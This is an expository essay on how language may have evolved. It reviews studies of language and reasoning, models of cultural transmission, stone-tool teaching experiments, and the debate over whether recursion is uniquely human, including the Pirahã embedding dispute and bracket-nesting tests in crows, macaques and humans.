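In 2009 the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas used a natural test among deaf signers in Managua, comparing adults who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language in its early years with adolescents who had learned the richer version that followed. They gave both groups a task that required little language and involved a person who holds a false belief. The adults used few signs for mental states, such as "know" or "think", and did poorly on the task, although they had many more years of social experience than the adolescents.

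Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years and found that those whose language developed also became better at reasoning about false beliefs. The groups were small and nobody assigned people to learn new signs, so some other change in their lives might have contributed. But the signers who improved were already adults, so slow maturation is an unlikely explanation.

The result supports the idea that language helps to build an ability, and it is consistent with the case of the man with aphasia who understood false beliefs after losing his grammar. It does not support the idea that syntax is the decisive factor, because the adults already had a shared language in which they could combine signs. They lacked signs for mental states and probably did not have conversations about them. Lupyan and colleagues note that people learn what others think mostly by being told.

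### Counting without number words

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon asked Pirahã adults to match collections of objects. They did well with two or three objects but became less accurate as the collections grew, as if they were estimating.

Michael Frank, Daniel Everett, Evelina Fedorenko and Edward Gibson repeated the tests in 2008. When the objects stayed in view, the Pirahã matched even large collections exactly by pairing objects one to one, but they made errors when they had to remember the quantity. Frank and his colleagues concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of exact quantities across time and place, and that they do not create the idea of an exact quantity.

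The Pirahã differ from people in industrial societies in many ways besides their vocabulary. Deaf Nicaraguans who use home sign, by contrast, live among people who count and handle money. A 2011 study found that they hold up the wrong number of fingers for some collections larger than three, and do not always match the size of such collections correctly. Lupyan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people without number words struggle with exact numbers, even in a numerate culture.

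Number words may also help adults while they think. In 2012 Frank, Fedorenko and others had English speakers repeat words while judging quantities. They made the same kind of errors as the Pirahã, but not when the second task was equally difficult and involved no words. Kean and colleagues are sceptical of such experiments in general, because repeating words can occupy the brain areas for hearing and moving the mouth rather than those for language. The case of S.A. shows that written digits can help in the same way, so the help seems to come from having symbols rather than grammar.

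People can also make a counting system open-ended without any change in their genes. Mind Hacks' *Abstract structure need not be based on language* (2005) describes a group in New Guinea who counted on a fixed series of body parts. After money reached them, they extended it with a rule for counting ever higher.

### A threshold inside one mind

Adults do not seem to reason in syntax, which is a problem for Berwick and Chomsky. Their theory requires that the first person with Merge benefited from it when no one else had it, but that person would have gained little if reasoning does not depend on language. They can avoid the problem by separating Merge from everything that aphasia destroys, but Merge might then be much older than language, in which case we could learn little from it about when language arose.

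The evidence that language builds abilities doesn't explain how a lone carrier would have benefited, either. Number words and signs for beliefs are useful to a learner only if other people already have them. The gains also seem to come separately. The adults in Managua had grammar for decades before they became good at reasoning about false beliefs, and the Pirahã have a full language without words for exact numbers. A child who learns to count crosses something like a threshold, from exact quantities up to about three to exact quantities of any size, but the community supplies the counting system.

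None of these studies shows what a mind was like before language evolved, because even deaf people without a language and people who have lost theirs inherited their brains from ancestors who had long used language. Better reasoners may have gained more from conversation, for example by spotting a lie or following a plan, so natural selection could have strengthened reasoning because people talked. Fedorenko and colleagues make no strong claims about evolutionary origins, but they think it more plausible that the brain networks for language and reasoning expanded in parallel than that one drove the others.

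## Language as a means of teaching, coordination and cumulative culture

A rival account attributes the gains from language to communication between people rather than to changes in individual thought. Language lets a group keep a member's knowledge after that person dies, and lets its members act together on things that are out of sight or have not happened yet. On this account, language is useful only if at least two people understand each other from the start, which fits a gradual origin better than a mutation in one person.

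*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, lists eight major changes in the history of life, including the origins of chromosomes, sex and many-celled bodies. The last is the change from primate societies to human societies with language. Most of these transitions altered how living things store and pass on information. The book distinguishes limited heredity, which can transmit only a few alternatives, from unlimited heredity. A chimpanzee tradition is limited, since a community either fishes for termites or doesn't. Genes are unlimited because a few kinds of unit in long sequences allow more messages than there will ever be organisms, and sentences are unlimited in the same way.

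This comparison gives a reason why language could have mattered so much, but it isn't evidence that it did. Language also differs from several of the transitions in that people who use it still reproduce independently. In those transitions, units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger, as cells do in a body.

### How a small gain in copying can save a skill

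Mathematical models show how better transmission could cause an abrupt change. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, asked when a skill can survive from one generation to the next if nobody reinvents it. Suppose a share p of the adults have the skill, each learner tries to learn from n adults met at random, and an attempt works with probability f if that adult has the skill. One attempt then succeeds with probability fp, and all n fail with probability (1 − fp)<sup>n</sup>. The share of the next generation with the skill is

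1 − (1 − fp)<sup>n</sup>

While a skill is rare, each person who has it passes it on to about nf learners. The skill survives only if nf is greater than 1. If nf is below 1, the people who have the skill don't replace themselves and it dies out, just as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person.

With two adults per learner, the long-run results are as follows.

| Chance that one attempt works (f) | Share who have the skill in the long run |
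|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 per cent |
| 0.50 | 0 per cent |
| 0.55 | 33 per cent |
| 0.60 | 56 per cent |
| 0.70 | 82 per cent |
| 0.80 | 94 per cent |

If f is 0.45 and everyone has the skill to begin with, 13 per cent still have it after ten generations, and eventually nobody does.

If each learner has only one model, a skill always dies out eventually unless copying is perfect. Even at a fidelity of f = 0.9, only 35 per cent of learners have it after ten generations. A useful skill might survive by keeping its owners alive longer, but at f = 0.9 it would have to lengthen their time as models by more than 11 per cent to avoid dying out. Enquist and colleagues consider effects of that size extremely unlikely, and a fidelity of 0.9 rare in humans. Even birdsong, which young birds learn from several tutors over many attempts, has an error rate of 15 to 25 per cent per generation.

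In small groups chance matters too, and most new skills disappear immediately. In simulations of groups of 30 to 100, Enquist and colleagues found that a small rise in f turned short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones. They suggest that language, teaching and careful imitation may have raised f, and that people have more chances to improve a skill that lasts longer.

The condition for survival depends on both n, the number of adults each child watches, and f, how well the child copies them. Watching four adults instead of two gives children the same advantage as copying twice as well. A more sociable group could therefore cross the threshold without any change in how its members communicate.

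The threshold applies to each skill separately, so the model supports a single great leap less strongly than it first appears to. If learners each have two people to copy, get each step of a technique right 90 per cent of the time, and fail if they get any step wrong, they can sustain techniques of up to six steps, because 0.9<sup>6</sup> is just above one half and 0.9<sup>7</sup> is just below it. At 95 per cent they can sustain thirteen. Each technique has a sharp threshold, but as copying improves, the longest technique that a group can keep grows steadily. An abrupt change in culture as a whole would need something more, such as a feedback in which new skills help people to invent or teach further skills.

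*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes simulations of this kind of feedback, in which brains and learning evolve together. Social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85 per cent, if social learning was already widespread. When most individuals began by learning alone, fidelity had to be close to 100 per cent. The simulations were designed to disfavour social learning, so these figures may be too high. Still, they suggest that a species would need a good deal of social learning before better copying could transform it.

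Some researchers doubt that fidelity is the right quantity to measure. Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, argue that imitation can spread a behaviour but is not accurate enough to keep it stable. *Culture without copying or selection* adds that accuracy can depend on what people are copying. If learners tend to drift toward the same easy or attractive form, a tradition can remain stable although nobody copies it exactly. This is a good objection to using one value of f for all behaviours, but it is weaker for a technique with many arbitrary-looking steps, because learners who make mistakes have no reason to drift back to the right sequence.

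### Lessons in stone flaking

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested how much communication helps people learn a skill that early humans certainly had. In the experiment, 184 students learned to strike sharp flakes from a flint core with a hammerstone, as the makers of Oldowan tools, the earliest widespread tools, did. Each student had five minutes to learn, tried to make as many good flakes as possible from one core, and then taught the next student. Trained experimenters taught the first student in each chain. The researchers paid students partly for their own results and, where teaching was allowed, partly for their pupil's.

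Every student had flint to practise on. One group saw only the tutor's finished flakes, and a second could also watch the tutor work. In a third group, which received basic teaching, tutors could slow down, turn to give the student a clear view, and adjust the student's grip. A fourth group could use any gestures, and a fifth could also talk. The table gives estimates for the first student in a chain.

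| Condition | Usable flakes | Total quality score | Chance that a blow yields a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 15.8 | 13.0 | 3 per cent |
| Watching the tutor | 18.3 | 15.7 | 4 per cent |
| Basic teaching | 19.6 | 15.4 | 6 per cent |
| Gesture | 21.7 | 19.8 | 7 per cent |
| Speech and gesture | 25.2 | 23.6 | 10 per cent |

Watching alone helped little, perhaps because the hammerstone strikes too fast for a novice to see what matters. Tutors who could talk passed on ideas such as the "platform angle", the angle of the edge that the hammerstone strikes. Naming this angle shows novices what to attend to, and they can use the same name when they teach others.

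Morgan and colleagues conclude that even simple toolmaking would have favoured better communication at every stage, from learning by watching to learning through full speech. They think that Oldowan tools may have changed so little for 700,000 years because toolmaking skills were passed on poorly, and that teaching, perhaps with a simple protolanguage, was in place when hand-axes appeared about 1.7 million years ago. In the University of St Andrews' *School of Rock*, Morgan describes this as reaching "a threshold level of communication".

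The experiment did not show such a threshold. Performance fell along the chains, and by the fifth student the taught groups were doing about as badly as the others. Advice about the angle was lost quickly, while advice to strike near the edge lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues attribute the decline to short lessons and too little time to practise, which is reasonable for a craft that takes years to master. Having only one tutor per student may be another cause, since a skill always declines under that condition in Enquist's model. The study is good evidence that talking speeds up initial learning, but testing whether it preserves a skill would require longer training and several tutors per student.

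### Improvement without speech

Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, separated speech from gesture, which Morgan had not done. They taught 71 students by gesture, by speech alone or by both, or gave them no lesson. Students taught by speech alone made an average of 3.3 usable flakes, no better than the 4.3 made by students with no lesson. Students taught by gesture averaged 5.8, and those taught by gesture and speech averaged 5.6. The group taught by both had the highest average quality, but it had only 11 members and did not differ significantly from the gesture group.

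The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Cataldo and colleagues point out that Morgan's talking group did not do significantly better than the gesture group on any single measure. Morgan's claim is about all six measures combined, and a small advantage on every one can add up to convincing evidence. Speech may therefore add something to gesture, but it is a poor substitute for gesture in manual tasks.

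Studies of tools that are harder to make have not found a clear benefit from spoken teaching either. Cataldo and colleagues describe one in which 24 people learned to make hand-axes. Those taught with words made axes as good as the others' but worse flakes. In another study, ten people taught with speech did no better than ten taught by gesture at Levallois flaking, in which the maker shapes a core so that a flake of a planned form comes off. With groups this small, only a large benefit would have been visible.

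In a 2009 experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, chains of people tried to build paper planes that flew far. The planes improved along the chains even when newcomers could only inspect earlier planes, without watching anyone build one or being taught. People can see most of how a plane was made by looking at it, and a bad one fails at once, so they can learn without a teacher. Morgan and colleagues suggest that this task was too easy for teaching to matter much.

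People can also work out the simplest stone techniques by themselves. Claudio Tennie and his colleagues gave 28 people stone and a puzzle that required a cutting tool, without instruction. The 25 who had no previous knowledge of stone flaking worked out early techniques. Tennie told *Discover* in *Stone Toolmaking May Not Have Required Cultural Transmission* that the cultural transmission of toolmaking probably began much later than archaeologists have assumed. This removes a reason for inferring teaching from Oldowan flakes, although modern people are already familiar with cutting tools. Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021) tested eleven chimpanzees in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, and none of them worked out these techniques.

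All of these volunteers had language, including those who only gestured or watched. They could describe the task to themselves and guess what a tutor intended. Results from silent lessons therefore show what people who have language can do without exchanging words, but not what a species without language could do.

### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can pass on

Experiments on animals avoid this problem. Two studies in 2024 challenged the view, long held by many researchers, that only humans could learn from others a skill they could not have worked out alone.

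Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box containing food. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to open the box.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues built a box that required bumblebees to perform two actions in order and gave them sugar only after the second. Bees that had up to 24 days with the box but no demonstrator failed to learn the sequence. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first action. About a third of the untrained bees that foraged with a demonstrator learned both actions without receiving that extra reward.

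Both species learned a skill they had failed to discover themselves, without needing language or a brain like ours. But human trainers supplied the invention in both cases, and no animal improved on it. The experiments demonstrate one part of cumulative culture, which is retaining a skill beyond what individuals invent alone, and only over a short time.

Wild chimpanzees may have gone slightly further. Some populations raid beehives with one tool to pound the hive open, another to break into the inner chamber and a third to swab up the honey. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues compared 15 foraging behaviours with genetic signs of migration between populations. The complex tool sets followed the genetic links, but the simplest behaviours, which involve no tools, did not, which suggests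 that migrating chimpanzees carried techniques with them. The findings also suggest that cumulative culture can begin without language, and that limited contact between groups, as well as limited communication, keeps it small.

### When tools outgrew individual invention

Archaeologists cannot observe learning in extinct species, but they can reconstruct the steps needed to make a tool. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted these steps for 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. To estimate what individuals can do without accumulated knowledge, they used chimpanzee tools, flakes made by inexperienced people, and random flaking. These sequences had one to six steps.

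| Period | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | Within the range of one to six |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports a study concluding that people came to rely on cumulative culture around 600 ka, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. In the two-model example, a group would have to copy each step correctly about 89 per cent of the time to keep a six-step technique and 96 per cent to keep an eighteen-step one. A modest improvement in communication could account for the change.

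The date of the rise is less certain than the rise itself. The last period covers all later tools, including those of modern humans, so the figure of 18 does not show that anyone was making 18-step tools when the period began. The date of 600,000 years ago is also based only on stone tools, and people could have had complicated wooden tools or medicines before then that left no trace.

People had also begun retaining skills far earlier. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no break in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge of flaking. If they learned it from each other, the skill survived for tens of thousands of generations without much improvement, which would count against the idea that lasting skills readily become cumulative. If instead people kept reinventing flaking, we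 can learn little about transmission from the long record.

Hand-axes raise a similar difficulty. *The acheulean handaxe* questions whether they were fully cultural, because tools changed much faster after hand-axes disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. The case for cultural transmission is stronger for later techniques. Fixing a stone point to a shaft, for example, involves preparing separate parts and an adhesive, and *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that novices would find this extremely hard to learn by watching.

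Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, tried to date teaching by scoring how people would have had to transmit each of 103 Stone Age practices, including tools, pigments, burials and sea crossings. They conclude that people could explain things openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, by 600 ka, and that the period from 200 to 100 ka was a tipping point for modern language. Their checks suggested that poor preservation had not distorted the order in which the practices appeared.

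The scores are informed opinions. Colagè and d'Errico changed about 12 per cent of them after consulting other specialists, which shows that experts broadly agree. But experts can share a mistake about what teaching a craft requires, and the stone-flaking experiments give some reason to think they overrate the importance of words.

Key, who links complex language to 600 ka, cites brain scans in which training in toolmaking changed connections between regions involved in planning and movement. If toolmakers with better-suited brains had more children, selection for toolmaking could have helped prepare the brain for language. The scans are consistent with this but cannot show that it happened, since learning many skills changes the brain.

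### Reputation, plans and norms

People also need language to manage each other, and this use may have been at least as important as teaching. Cataldo and colleagues cite a study of the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, who spend about 80 per cent of their evening conversation on social topics and stories, and who hardly ever talk about technical knowledge.

Cooperation based on reputation also has a threshold. In a model by Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund, people help those who are known to help others. Such help can last only if the chance of knowing another person's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit. If help costs the giver 1 and is worth 4 to the receiver, people must know the reputations of more than a quarter of those they meet. Someone who has personally seen how only 5 per cent of them behave falls short. If five friends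 each tell that person about a different 5 per cent, the figure rises to 30 per cent.

Gossip of this kind needs very little grammar. "Bako thief" is enough to warn a listener if the group has names and a word for thief. To say that Bako robbed Ana and not the reverse, speakers need a fixed word order or some other way of marking who did what to whom. A listener also wants to know where the story came from, because Ana may hold a grudge. "Ana says that Bako robbed her" puts one sentence inside another, but "Bako robbed Ana. Ana said so" conveys nearly the same information without recursion.

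Planning together demands more of language, though simple cooperation needs none. Wolves and chimpanzees hunt in groups without words, by watching each other. Bickerton proposed in *Adam's Tongue* (2009) that the first step beyond animal calls was a signal for a large carcass out of sight, which a few people used to recruit enough others to drive away rival scavengers. Such a signal must refer to something absent, which honeybees do in their dances without syntax. Key suggests that the more steps and partners a hunt involves, the more its success depends on complex language.

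Grammar is most useful when a plan depends on conditions. "If the herd crosses before you see smoke, wait at the ford" gives a distant partner an instruction for a situation that may never arise. A partner who hears only "herd cross, no smoke, wait ford" cannot tell whether it is a condition, a prediction or a report. Hunters who know the valley could guess the meaning or rehearse the plan beforehand. Syntax should therefore have helped most when people began to cooperate with strangers, who lacked the shared experience to do either.

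Children can learn some norms without language by seeing what others punish, but many human norms govern relations that nobody can see. Among the Ju/'hoansi, the owner of the arrow that killed an animal traditionally has charge of sharing out the meat, even if somebody else shot the arrow. A child could not easily infer this from watching people cut up a carcass. Explaining it requires words for ownership and a way to relate the owner, the arrow, the hunter and the meat. Exceptions and disputes require more, but a few sentences joined by "but" and "if" would cover most of them, so none of this needs sentences of unlimited length.

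Social uses could also explain why most languages are spoken. *Why human language may be intertwined with fire* (Little, 2026, *Scientific American*) describes a proposal by researchers at St Andrews that campfires gave people time for stories but too little light to convey the whole meaning by gesture. Stories concern absent people and past or imaginary events, and teach listeners how to behave. The proposal fits the evening talk of the Ju/'hoansi, but the habits of living people cannot show when speech began, and controlled fire may be much older or younger than the first stories.

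Cooperation among thousands of strangers came very late. People had the capacity for language before they spread from Africa around 60,000 years ago, but the first cities are only about 6,000 years old. Farming, stored food and, later, writing and officials let people keep agreements with others they would never meet. Language was probably necessary for such institutions, because their rules and offices exist only as long as people can describe them to each other, but people had full language for tens of thousands of years without developing them.

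## Whether recursion is the defining human capacity

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) proposed in *The Faculty of Language* that the only uniquely human part of language may be recursion, which allows sentences to be extended without limit. Teaching a craft, gossiping and planning a hunt all go better with some grammar, but none of them requires sentences of unlimited length.

### The broad and the narrow faculty

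Hauser and colleagues divide the language capacity into a broad and a narrow faculty. The broad faculty includes the systems people use to perceive and produce speech or signs, the systems they use for concepts and intentions, and the computations that connect the two. The narrow faculty includes only those computations. The researchers hypothesize that it consists of recursion and its links to sound and meaning, and that animals share most or all of the rest of the broad faculty.

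Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch reached their 2002 hypothesis, that recursion is the only uniquely human component of language, by elimination. If another species has a trait, the trait did not evolve specifically for human language. People hear an artificial sound halfway between "d" and "t" as one or the other, and researchers once took this for an adaptation to speech. They later found similar perceptual boundaries in chinchillas, macaques and birds. The low position of the human larynx also looked like an adaptation to speech until biologists found it in several other mammals.

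Pinker and Jackendoff (2005), in *The faculty of language*, object that much of what is left after this elimination is not recursive. English speakers say "she walks" but "they walk", and "he saw her" but not "him saw she". The plural ending sounds like "s" in "cats" and "z" in "dogs". None of these rules puts a phrase inside another phrase, and no other animal is known to have them. Words are another non-recursive part of language. Pinker and Jackendoff also point to the anatomy of the human vocal tract and the brain's control of it.

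Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky replied that many of Pinker and Jackendoff's examples were irrelevant to their original argument. The dispute depends largely on what counts as a link between recursion and sound. If rules for word endings and sound patterns count, most of the examples belong to the narrow faculty, which is then no longer narrow, and if they don't, the examples contradict the original hypothesis.

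Even if recursion were the only part of language unique to humans, other parts could still have had to evolve in our lineage. Songbirds can copy new sounds, but chimpanzees learn to speak only a few badly articulated words even after intensive training. Hauser and colleagues accept that the ability to copy sounds, though not unique to humans, may be new in our lineage.

### Embedding in Pirahã

Everett (2005) described an apparent counterexample to this proposal in *Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã*. Drawing on nearly three decades of work with the Pirahã, he claimed that their language has no embedding. In his analysis, speakers put separate phrases or sentences side by side where English speakers put one inside another.

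| English | Pirahã, roughly word for word |
|---|---|
| "I said that Kó'oí intends to leave" | "My saying. Kó'oí he intends to leave" |
| "He knows how to make arrows well" | "He sees attractively. Arrow-making" |
| "I want the hammock that Chico sold" | "I hammock want. Chico he what sold" |
| "That is Kó'oí's son's daughter" | "Ísaabi daughter that is. Kó'oí son, the same" |

The full stops are part of Everett's analysis. The arrow sentence, *hi ob-áa'áí kahaí kai-sai*, could also be read as a single sentence with "arrow-making" as the object of "sees". Everett rejects this reading because Pirahã objects normally come before the verb, and "arrow-making" can come at the beginning or end of the sentence but never in the usual place for an object. He also reports that speakers reject two possessors in a row, as in "Kó'oí's son's daughter".

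Everett explains these gaps by a cultural rule that limits talk to what the speaker, or someone alive at the time, has witnessed, and limits each utterance to one event. The first limit is weak support for the second, because someone who watched Chico sell a hammock and now wants it has witnessed everything in "I want the hammock that Chico sold". Everett also says that one possessor is enough because every Pirahã knows every other, but this would explain why two possessors are rare, not why speakers reject them.

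Andrew Nevins, David Pesetsky and Cilene Rodrigues published a reanalysis of Pirahã in 2009, based largely on Everett's own data. They argued that he had been right earlier, when he described clauses like "arrow-making" as embedded. In many languages whose objects come before the verb, a clause that serves as an object comes after the verb. German speakers also reject two possessors in a row before a noun. They can say the equivalent of "Hans's car" but not "Hans's car's engine". Germans don't have the cultural rule Everett proposed, so something else must explain the restriction in German, and it might also explain the one in Pirahã.

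Everett (2009) replied that his argument had never required any one gap to be unique to Pirahã. He claims that one cultural principle explains a set of gaps that would otherwise be a coincidence. This is a fair account of his argument, but it makes the principle hard to test. Finding the same gaps in a language with a different culture would not count against it. A counterexample would be a community that follows the principle and still uses plenty of embedding, and nobody has reported one.

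The two sides had been arguing over selected sentences, so Futrell, Stearns and colleagues (2016) searched ordinary speech. *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã* covers 17 stories with 1,149 sentences and 6,830 words. The missionary linguist Steve Sheldon recorded 13 of the stories in the 1970s, and Everett, a co-author of the study, collected the other four. The researchers looked for nested possessors, embedded clauses, relative clauses and words like "that" or "because", and found no unambiguous case of any of them.

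Some Pirahã sentences are ambiguous as evidence of recursion. One storyteller says something like "Xoii he thus *hi* sibling's companion angry". If *hi* means "his", the sentence contains "his brother's wife", with one possessor inside another. But *hi* can also mean "he", and Pirahã speakers often repeat the subject, so *hi* may just repeat it here. In another story, "the foreign woman was there" comes directly before "began dreaming". It could be a clause embedded as the object of "dreaming", or a separate sentence.

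The result depends partly on where sentences are judged to end. The original transcriptions had 745 sentences. The researchers split many of them, following Everett's later analysis, and once a sentence is split, neither part can count as embedded in the other. They published both versions so that others can check.

The collection is also small, at 1,149 sentences. In a set of English telephone conversations, nested possessors occur 1.6 times per 1,000 sentences. If Pirahã speakers used them equally often, a collection of this size would contain about two on average, and about one such collection in six would contain none. Futrell and colleagues call their findings tentative. They show that a grammar without embedding fits the stories, but they do not claim that it is the best one.

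### Three claims about recursion

The dispute mixed three claims that need different evidence. One is that every language uses embedded clauses. A single language without them would refute this claim, and Pirahã may be one. The Pirahã stories make it a serious candidate, but the reanalysis and the small number of sentences leave the question open.

A different claim is that every speaker could learn a language with embedded clauses. To refute it, someone would have to find Pirahã children who grew up among Portuguese speakers and could not learn to say "the hammock that Chico sold". Nobody has reported this, and Everett's explanation implies the opposite, since it attributes the lack of embedded clauses in Pirahã to culture. He also reports that Pirahã has only three vowels, but nobody concludes that a Pirahã baby couldn't learn the vowels of English, a comparison Fitch and colleagues made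 in 2005.

The remaining claim is that the capacity for recursion explains what is unique about humans. No human language can refute it, because speakers might have the capacity without using it in their grammar. Refuting it would require finding recursion in another animal or showing that something else explains what is unique about humans. But Pirahã does count against a related idea, that people need embedded clauses to convey complicated thoughts. If Everett is right, Pirahã speakers report intentions, skills and family relations in short sentences and leave listeners to connect them.

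Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues also argued that recursion in the 2002 proposal meant Merge, not embedded clauses. On this reading, any sentence of more than two words is recursive, because Merge applies to its own output, as in "Bill played accordion". A language without embedded clauses, as Pirahã is claimed to be, would then not refute the proposal. But a list of slots for subject, object and verb also yields three-word sentences without recursion, so sentence length is evidence of Merge only for someone who already believes that Merge builds sentences. And the one example that Hauser and colleagues gave of unlimited length was adding "Mary thinks that" to a sentence, which creates an embedded clause.

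### Testing animals on nested patterns

If animals could learn nested patterns, recursion would not be uniquely human. In 2004 Fitch and Hauser tested this with cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. The researchers played strings of syllables, with a woman speaking the A syllables and a man speaking the B syllables. Some monkeys heard alternating strings such as ABAB. Others heard strings such as AABB and AAABBB, a pattern that a finite-state device cannot handle at every length. The next day, the researchers played strings that followed or broke the familiar pattern and watched whether the monkeys looked toward the loudspeaker. The monkeys noticed violations of the alternating pattern but not of the other one, while human adults noticed violations of both.

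Two years later, Timothy Gentner and colleagues trained eleven starlings to tell AABB from ABAB, using rattles and warbles from starling song. Nine learned to do so after many thousands of trials.

A bird can tell a string of rattles followed by warbles from one that alternates between them without recognizing any nesting. It can count the rattles and warbles, or notice that the first string changes from rattles to warbles only once. Rattles and warbles are not paired the way each verb is paired with a particular noun in "the cat the dog chased escaped". Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Recursive sequence generation in crows* that a proper test needs items that come in pairs.

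In 2020 Stephen Ferrigno and three colleagues showed people and macaques four brackets in random places on a touchscreen and rewarded them for touching the brackets in the order { ( ) } or { [ ] }. They then showed round and square brackets together for the first time and accepted any order. American adults, American children and adults of the Tsimane', an Amazonian people, tended to nest one pair inside the other, as in ( [ ] ). The macaques nested the pairs more often than they crossed them, as in ( [ ) ], only after training on two more lists.

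Liao and colleagues repeated the test with two carrion crows. A bird pecking at random would produce each of the first three kinds of order in the table 8 per cent of the time.

| Order of pecks | Example | Share of 212 test trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | ( [ ] ) | 38 per cent |
| Crossed | ( [ ) ] | 18 per cent |
| One pair after the other | [ ] | 8 per cent |
| Anything else | ] ( [ ) | 36 per cent |

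The crows nested the brackets about as often as the children had, and more often than the macaques had before their extra training. Liao and colleagues rule out two simple habits as explanations. A crow that only pecked opening brackets before closing ones would nest and cross the pairs equally often. A crow that only followed each bracket with the one that had followed it in training would finish one pair before starting the other.

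A crow can produce a nested sequence by combining two learned habits: pecking opening brackets first, and pecking ] straight after [. It would peck ( and then [, follow with ] out of habit, and have only ) left. Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot argued in 2023 that associations of this kind account for the crows' results. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) describes how animals learn chains of behaviour in a similar way, because each action leads to a new situation that prompts the next.

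The crows also learned lists of three pairs. When tested on new combinations, they nested all three pairs in 579 of 1,343 trials (43 per cent), compared with less than 1 per cent expected from random pecking. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time when every bracket could keep its position from training. The rate was 31 per cent when two pairs had held the same position in training, so remembering positions could not fully determine the order.

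Liao and colleagues consider the 31 per cent compelling evidence of recursion, and they report that a simple model based on remembered positions did not fit the birds' responses. However, a crow that remembered positions and settled ties at random would nest the second kind of combination half as often as the first, and 31 is close to half of 65. A recursive rule learned from two pairs should work for three without new training, but the crows trained on three pairs before being tested on them, so the experiment did not test this.

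Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025), in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, trained baboons to match pictures by shape or by colour, depending on a symbol. In three experiments, the animals did not apply the rule beyond the combinations they had memorised, though in a fourth they did better at relearning when the rule stayed the same. The task involved no embedding, but it shows that animals can perform well on trained items without having learned a general rule.

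Lameira, Hardus and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, reported evenly spaced calls within longer, evenly spaced series. *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* (2025) claims to find a third level in the alarm calls of Sumatran females and presents it as evidence that recursion evolved gradually. These are nested rhythms, like the ticks of a clock between its chimes. An animal can keep a fixed number of rhythms going at once without a recursive rule, one that applies to its own output, and nobody has shown that the inner series changes the meaning of the outer one.

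### How people handle nested patterns

People may not solve the bracket task by recursion either. In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) had 100 adults touch blue and red shapes on a screen. Half had to touch the red shapes in the reverse order of the matching blue ones, making a nested pattern. The others had to repeat the blue order, making a crossed pattern. Both groups trained on four shapes, then went on to six and eight.

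The adults found the crossed patterns easier than the nested ones, although nested patterns should be easier for anyone who stores the shapes in a stack, where the last item stored is the first to come out. The timing of their touches suggested that they kept the blue shapes as a list and went through it from the start to find each match, as people do when they repeat a telephone number backwards. Ferrigno and colleagues also stress how little the task resembles a sentence. In "the cat the dog chased ran", the inner clause identifies which cat ran, but an inner pair of shapes gives no information about the outer pair.

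The same difficulty appears in real languages. In the 1980s, Emmon Bach and colleagues compared German, which nests the verbs at the end of certain clauses, with Dutch, which crosses them. German speakers had more trouble understanding nested sentences than Dutch speakers had understanding crossed sentences with the same meaning.

It is also unclear whether nesting in language and nesting elsewhere depend on the same ability. *Recursion beyond language* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: people might convert pictures or music into a form that Merge can handle, each mental system might have its own way of nesting, or all of them might share one general ability. Only the first makes nesting elsewhere depend on language, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that the men with severe aphasia could still do calculations with brackets.

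### Unbounded rules and a few levels of embedding

Fred Karlsson searched for nested clauses in seven European languages and reported in 2007 that writers never put more than three inside one another in the middle of a sentence, and that speakers hardly ever go beyond one. Hauser and colleagues attribute such limits to memory, which they place outside the language faculty. Similarly, most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they know the rule and can finish with a pencil. A reader with a pencil can also work out "the rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped". This is reasonable evidence that people's grammar allows more nesting than their memory can handle, although a reader who solves a sentence like a puzzle may be using something other than everyday grammar.

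*The language faculty that wasn't* argues instead that people learn to handle nested structures one construction at a time, using a general ability to learn sequences. On this account, the limits on nesting come from that ability and from experience with a particular language, not from memory restricting an unbounded rule. This directly explains why people are better at some nested patterns than others. It has more trouble explaining how some people cope with a level of nesting they have never met. In the experiments in *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people learned patterns with one, two and three levels, and about 40 per cent then got the first four-level pattern right.

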